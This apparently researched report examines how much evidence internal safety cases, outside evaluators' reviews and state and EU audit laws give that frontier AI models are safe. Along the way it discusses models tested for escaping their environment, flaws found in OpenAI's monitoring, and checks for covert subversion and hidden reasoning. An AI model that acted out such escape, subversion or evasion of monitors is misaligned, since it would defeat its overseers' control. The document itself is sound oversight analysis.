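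The case would also show how much depends on each claim. Suppose four claims each have a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the argument needs all four, it has about a 19% chance of failing. If any one is enough to prevent harm, the argument fails only if all four are false, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160,000. Two developers could both report "four layers of protection" even if one needs all four to work and the other needs only one.

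Readers can then question the evidence for each claim. For example, OpenAI tests its training environment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape it or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is better evidence than a test by people alone, but it may not show what a more capable model could do.

The main weakness of safety cases is that their writers may already have chosen the conclusion. A team that has to argue a system is safe enough may look mainly for supporting evidence and stop when the case seems persuasive. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Anthropic called its 2025 document a "risk report" partly to make clear that it described the existing risk and did not argue that it met a predetermined level.

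OpenAI's proposal could make this problem better or worse. IT之家 reports that it would hold the managers in charge of a run responsible for the run's safety case and for their response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but unless the reviews reward people for finding problems, it would also give them a reason to write a persuasive case and describe incidents as minor.

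A developer could ask a separate team to write the strongest argument against the run, then show the arguments for and against to the people who can veto it. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), both a governance board and an outside organisation should also approve the safety case before the company internally uses a model that could greatly speed up AI research.

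### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Around the time OpenAI published its proposal, it fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on keeping models' written reasoning useful for monitoring.

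OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired staffers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October, it added that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI gave no details of the breach in that statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

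*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, found that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the incident. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

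The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. They also say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.
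- Balesni was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first.
- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes.

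Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence. But employees who had broken the rules would also have a reason to call their dismissal retaliation. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules were unclear. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way.

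In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that the company fired him for taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Even if all these dismissals were justified, they could make later approvals less informative by making the remaining staff afraid to object. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties.

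Suppose, with invented figures, that someone at a developer objects in writing to 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Safe models are then four times as likely as unsafe ones to draw no objection, a likelihood ratio of 4. If fear halves the number of objections, 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones draw none, and the ratio falls to 1.5. For someone who starts out 90% confident that a model is safe, the absence of objections should raise that confidence to about 97% if staff object freely, but only to about 93% if fear halves their objections.

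An outsider could check whether a developer protects employees who object by running an anonymous staff survey and finding out what happened to the careers of those who raised concerns. An independent body could also review any dismissal of safety staff, with access to evidence the company won't publish.

In a letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi argues that it would have said so anyway, and that only actions that involve a sacrifice or are otherwise credible could reassure staff. In November, OpenAI agreed to let several outside organisations assess its models from within the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally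 confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

### How much do developers promise in writing?

Few developers commit to many of these conditions in their safety frameworks. Overall scores in SaferAI's 2025 ratings ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

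| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers most of the conditions above. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies scored above zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. At least one developer already promises much of what SaferAI looks for in governance, so others could probably do the same without waiting for better tests.

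SaferAI's standard is open to dispute because it comes from an earlier paper by some of its staff and borrows from industries with decades more experience. The ratings also measure written commitments rather than what companies do. Anthropic published its Stress-Testing Team's review as a pilot before its policy required one, while another company might promise a review and carry it out badly. Since the ratings came out, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and OpenAI (2026) has added a second framework.

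Written commitments are still useful to outsiders because they make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. SaferAI found that some developers had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Many developers also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company could decide not to pause without breaking its commitment.

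## What makes an outside evaluator's approval credible?

A developer employs the people who make its internal approvals, however well it organises the process. An outside evaluator can avoid that conflict of interest but may still depend on the developer in other ways. A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may see only what the developer chooses to show it, and an evaluator with excellent access may not be free to publish what it finds.

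### How independence can fail

An outsider can ask separately about an evaluator's money, selection, access, methods, control of the text, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

The most familiar problem is that an evaluator whose income depends on pleasing the developer has a reason to go easy on it, just as Gujarat's pollution auditors went easy on the companies that paid them. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

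Even when an evaluator's funding is secure, the developer usually chooses it, and could ask several evaluators and publicise only the approvals. Suppose a developer asks three evaluators who, like the strict approver described earlier, each pass 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and whose mistakes are independent. Almost all safe models would get at least one approval, but so would about 27% of unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 3.7. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors in this way.

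Access limits what even an honest evaluator can notice. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can't tell whether its training rewarded deception, or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitors. But access isn't enough if the developer chooses the method. A developer could open all its files and then ask the evaluator only to repeat its own tests, and any flaw in those tests would also affect the evaluator's results. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria.

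An evaluator may reach its own conclusion without having the final say over the wording. Anthropic could edit METR's summary in the Opus 5.5 system card, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Even an evaluator that controls the wording might have to keep most of its report private.

A developer could punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding by suing it, ending its funding or not inviting it back. Donations protect METR from losing a fee, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

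Being strong in one of these respects doesn't make up for failing in another. A well-funded, well-informed evaluator that can't publish its findings may help the developer fix faults, but it gives outsiders no new evidence that the model is safe.

### Why deeper access brings more secrecy

METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 without the company's involvement. DeepSeek had no right to remove anything from the results, but METR could not see how the company trained its models or used them internally.

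For its report on AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, METR received much more, including the raw written reasoning of each company's most capable internal model. In return, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

METR and Redwood Research had more access to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, in a pilot of embedded evaluation, where outside evaluators work within a developer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood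 have not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in the future.

Anthropic's redaction of most of METR's strongest evidence in November fits the same pattern. Developers have real reasons for this secrecy. According to CNA, they worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and a detailed account of how to get past a company's monitors could help attackers.

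GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that having evaluators work inside the developer can partly ease the conflict, because it allows deeper access under stronger security controls. A company that would never email out its code can let evaluators read it on a device that stays in the building. But this only helps evaluators see more, and doesn't settle how much of what they see they can tell the public.

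An evaluator's approval can be much stronger evidence of safety if the evaluator has the right to disclose redactions. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it can publish freely, a report of no serious fault is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the developer can quietly remove half of the serious findings, 60% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones get an apparently clean report, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. A clean report should then raise someone's confidence that a model is safe from 90% to 93.4%, compared with 97.6% if the evaluator could publish freely.

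If the evaluator can at least state that the developer removed something important, readers can tell which reports to discount, and a clean report without such a warning has a ratio of 4.5 again. The warning helps less if developers redact something important from almost every report, because readers can then no longer use it to tell good results from bad ones.

### What evaluators and researchers have asked for

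On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter on how developers should host outside evaluators. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
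- Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. Developers can redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable methods. Protection includes safeguards against lawsuits and funding that would continue after a critical report.
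- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms for outside evaluations, as a first step toward turning such conditions into rules. METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, were early adopters. If evaluators describe their terms in the same format, readers can more easily compare the conditions behind two reports. But an evaluator can follow the standard by disclosing that its access was poor, so following it doesn't guarantee good access.

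Brundage and colleagues suggested a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", instead of a minimum, to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they examine the whole organisation and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth level, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

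The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. That would require evaluators to see more non-public information and to examine more broadly how the company manages risk. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, in which METR had to assume good faith on many questions, fell far short of the fourth.

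GovAI focuses more on how to set up an embedded assessment. It identifies seven design questions, about scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation (whom evaluators can turn to if they find something serious or meet resistance). It recommends starting now with at least three subjects: how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

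Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, starts from specific claims about safety. In its pilot at OpenAI, it plans to test four, which thezvi quotes:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
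- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An evaluator can show that one of these claims is false, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that a model is aligned. The list also shows how the claims depend on each other. If the last claim were false and the model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence for the third claim. But an evaluator who tests only the listed claims could overlook a danger that nobody thought to list.

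| | Access | Scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Equal to highly privileged employees | Models, serious incidents and company practices | Not specified |
| Brundage and colleagues | Deeper at each level | Four types of risk, across the whole company | Periodic reviews, reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring |
| GovAI | Similar to employees | At least agent monitoring, agent permissions and alignment | Continuous, with reports at least quarterly |
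| Apollo's pilot | Whatever the agreed claims require | Four claims about subversion | Four months, with two reports |

The proposals disagree most about what to do when a developer won't give full access. Under the Forum's standard, the resulting evaluation isn't credible. Brundage and colleagues would let it go ahead but label it with a low level of assurance. The Forum's approach is probably better for negotiating with a developer, because if all evaluators insist on the same minimum, the developer can't easily find one who will accept less. But someone reading a finished report needs something like the assurance levels, since almost no report today would meet all five conditions.

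The Forum allows a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to prefer the second position, since plants paid auditors fees that did not formally depend on the result, and the auditors still passed most violations.

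Evaluators helped write these standards. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and staff of METR and Transluce signed the Forum's letter. Their organisations would gain work and influence if developers adopted the proposals, but they also know first-hand what developers have refused to show them.

### From a promise to four agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like that of its employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published what it wanted from outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it hoped they would challenge its assumptions and judge the evidence in its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions in those cases. It also wanted them to test its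 protections against jailbreaks and against its models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would get time to fix faults before an assessor published them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have access to | What it can publish |
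|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
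| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Findings on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 17 times as much work as the two researchers from METR and Redwood could do in the three-week summer pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

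The agreements meet some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run OpenAI selected for it. Transluce has editorial control and can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

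Transluce and Apollo can also tell readers how redactions affect their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns inside the company, whereas the Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests. Transluce's summary of its terms also lists no protection against retaliation.

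Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited too, covering only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful only if Apollo can tell why OpenAI withheld something.

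### What can an employee tell an evaluator?

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a developer can let evaluators talk to staff and still influence what the evaluators learn. OpenAI selects the employees, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof.

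Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and, if it found one, publish that finding. If the records were inconclusive, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not repeat the engineer's claim.

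The attestation rule has a sensible purpose. An employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a false accusation could seriously harm the company. A formal statement from OpenAI is also easier to hold against it later than a casual remark. But the rule makes it hardest to publish the most valuable testimony, an insider's account of something that left no record and that managers would prefer not to confirm.

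The rule about approaching Apollo probably does more damage. Employees can't report a problem quietly if OpenAI has to know before the conversation can proceed, and OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers in a dispute about contact with outsiders. If Apollo heard nothing alarming from OpenAI's staff, that could be because nothing was wrong or because employees with worries stayed away. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR contact its employees privately in 2025.

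### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's two main reasons for the programme are that public reports can give people "a clearer view" of how developers handle risk, and that access to internal resources helps assessors find failures the company had not anticipated. OpenAI adds that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed in September. It was also under pressure because California had just sued it over safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

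The critics mostly object that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to quietly walk back.

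Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors and decides which of its staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives readers some reason for caution. But the article also cites a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, where the company acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted its evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

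OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI is partly right about standards, since nobody had a settled procedure. But the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI knew what many evaluators considered necessary.

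Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This restriction is easier to defend than some of the others, because any company would want such checks before showing outsiders its most valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to exclude a persistent critic. Outsiders would have some protection against that if evaluators could publish how many people a developer rejected and on which of these grounds. Transluce will do something similar for information by reporting what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

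The agreements do not deliver the access that Altman promised. thezvi agrees, but he welcomes them because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible. The agreements are still better than testing a finished model for a few days. But their four tasks leave out large subjects, including whether a member of the public could get a model to help with a biological weapon, which OpenAI had listed in September among its priorities for outside assessors.

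Less is public about how Anthropic will carry out its own pledge. Its closest arrangement is probably METR's study of its research speed. The study began in mid-August, about a month before the pledge, so it shows that Anthropic was already willing to give deep access, but not what terms it will offer evaluators.

In its letter, the Forum also welcomes public calls for embedded evaluation from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The terms of an agreement are much better evidence of what a company will accept than a public call, which is easy to make. However, Google and Meta let METR test their internal models in early 2026, before any of these statements.

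### Why an evaluator's report is not an approval

An outside evaluator, like a red team, answers particular questions, and somebody else has to weigh those answers along with the other factors in a release decision. Apollo could find that all four of its claims about subversion hold, and the model could still be too dangerous to release because its filters are weak. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, but that was not a recommendation to release it.

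Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Otherwise, a company could keep citing a report long after changing the system it describes.

One argument for giving evaluators a veto over releases is that, without one, a developer can receive a damning report and release the model anyway. Nothing in Transluce's published terms, for example, would let it stop OpenAI from doing so. A veto would also prevent a company from treating an evaluation as a formality.

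But a veto would make an evaluator responsible for a value judgement that it has no public mandate to make. If a negative report could cost a developer billions of dollars, the developer would also fight much harder over who the evaluators are and what they see, and an evaluator that needs to be invited back might become more cautious about objecting. And if several evaluators each had a veto, their mistaken refusals would add up. If each of four evaluators wrongly objected to 10% of safe models, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about 34%.

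For now, it would be better to let evaluators take their findings directly to someone who already has the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, that could be the Safety and Security Committee, which can supposedly halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain. Since Transluce will send its full findings there, a serious warning would reach people who could act on it. The committee could also be required to answer such warnings in writing and publish whether it followed them. But it is part of OpenAI's governance, so it can't replace a public authority that answers to voters.

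### The case against relying on outsiders

Outside evaluators know less than the people they check and may have little time to catch up. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

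More time would help outside evaluators, but they have some advantages over insiders. They can compare several companies, and they ask questions that employees no longer think to ask. METR found a mistake in Anthropic's account of its own training by asking for details. These advantages are a good reason to combine the two kinds of evidence, with insiders supplying the knowledge and outsiders checking how the company uses it.

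The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to fix. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as its independent testers. METR and Apollo also appear in the November 2026 agreements, and METR has done most of the outside reviews of Anthropic. If these organisations all miss the same kind of fault, it may go undetected at every developer they assess, and a second report from the same small group adds less than it seems to.

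Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to help the field grow, and an "auditor of auditors" to keep standards from falling as it grows, similar to the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Outsiders could then rely on that body to check the evaluators, but it would take time to build and would need scarce experts of its own.

People also move between evaluators and developers. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it, and one who has just left OpenAI may be judging the work of friends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments cover these as well as conflicts of interest. However, long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts.

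Organisations can have the same conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so outsiders should treat it more like internal testing than an independent review.

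The last objection is that outside evaluation could reassure people too much. Suppose 100 models in 1,000 are unsafe, 30 because they would covertly work against their developer and 70 for other reasons. A perfect assessment of subversion would catch the 30 and pass the other 970. About 92.8% of those would be safe, up from 90% before the assessment. Someone who heard only that independent experts had worked inside the company for four months would probably expect a much bigger improvement.

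People may also feel reassured before the evaluators have found anything. OpenAI announced its agreements in mid-November, and Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December. Until the evaluators publish their findings, the agreements show mainly that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders examine its models, which is only weak evidence that the models are safe.

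## What do laws and public pledges accept as proof?

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators are voluntary, so another developer could decline to sign any. A law can require every large developer to accept an outside check, but most current rules rely on the developer's own account of its safety work. New York, California and Illinois all let a company release a model without anyone else's approval.

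Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts laws that mainly require disclosure, including California's and New York's, with the Illinois law, which adds independent verification. The rules also differ in what the checker must examine and what effect a favourable result has.

| Rule or pledge | Whose approval counts | What someone must check | Who chooses and pays an outside checker | Legal effect of a favourable result |
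|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk uses | The developer's | Whether the system meets the legal requirements | Nobody has to | The developer may sell the system |
| EU, some biometric systems | An authorised outside body's | Whether the system meets the legal requirements | The developer | The developer may sell the system |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The developer's | Severe risks from the model | The developer, with exceptions | It helps to show compliance |
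| Illinois | The developer's | Whether the developer followed the law and its own policy | The developer | None stated |
| California | The developer's | The developer's own risk assessment | The developer, if it wants one | A court can consider the audit |
| New York | The developer's | The developer's own risk assessment | Nobody has to | None from an outside audit |
| White House Accord | The developer's | Whether the developer's controls work as intended | The accord does not specify | None |

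### Self-certification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many AI systems as high-risk based on their use, such as screening job applicants, grading exams or deciding who gets a loan. For most of these uses, Article 43 lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, do the assessment itself. The provider checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules.

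Some biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, need an outside check unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. A "notified body", an organisation authorised by a national authority, does this check by examining the provider's quality management and documents. The provider normally chooses the body and pays its fees. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's approval process, which may also involve a notified body.

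A certificate from a notified body is valid for at most four or five years, and authorities can still investigate a certified system and order the provider to fix or withdraw it.

Providers don't have to meet the EU's duties for high-risk AI yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

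Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how to do this, and developers who follow it can cite that as evidence of compliance.

Under the Code, developers must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each such risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

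Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers could use the second exception often. A developer might also offer terms so poor that good evaluators refuse, although the Code requires adequate access, information and time. The Code leaves the final judgement to the developer, but it still comes closer than the American rules to requiring outside evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

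### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits it requires start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

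Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

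The developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it complied with these duties. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

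Suppose a company's framework promises a two-day test before each release to check whether the model helps people make biological weapons. If the company runs the test and acts on the result as promised, an auditor could report full compliance, even if a two-day test would miss most dangerous models.

The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish the report and a summary, with redactions for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to explain how the redactions affect the findings.

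The Act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't name the auditor as someone they can report to. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about contact with outsiders, so employees might well want explicit protection before they tell an auditor about their doubts.

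A clean audit gives the developer no stated protection from lawsuits, and the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. A bad audit could give the attorney general evidence that the company broke its own framework. The maximum penalty for that is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company that meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

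New York's RAISE Act and California's 2025 law on advanced AI also require developers to disclose how they assess and manage risks, but neither requires yearly independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Does a California audit protect a developer in court?

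In September 2026, California adopted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Under SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

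The drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legal benefit of passing an assessment shrank as the bill went through the legislature. An early draft made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved body had certified the model at the time. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

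The enacted law includes neither provision. It says that an audit's compliance with one of the agency's chosen standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore use such an audit as evidence, but doesn't get immunity from it.

This is better than the earlier drafts because approvals vary in strength. Under a presumption of reasonable care, a certificate from a body that passed everyone would have helped the developer as much as one from a strict body. A court can now ask how strict the auditor was and what it examined. The clause also covers unfavourable audits, so an audit that found faults the developer then ignored could help the injured person.

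The legislature also narrowed what auditors examine. An earlier draft defined an audit as checking whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability and security requirements of state law. The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one draft would also have created "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum, but the final law does not include them. A designated organisation can still offer to assess a model's risks for a developer who wants it.

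The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while taking part in its audit. The enacted version dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors working for the client for 12 months after the audit. People who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit while employed by the client must still wait 12 months before auditing it.

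Each audit report must state what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. That would make a clean result much easier to interpret, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the client. A hospital manager who wants to read it may have to ask the developer.

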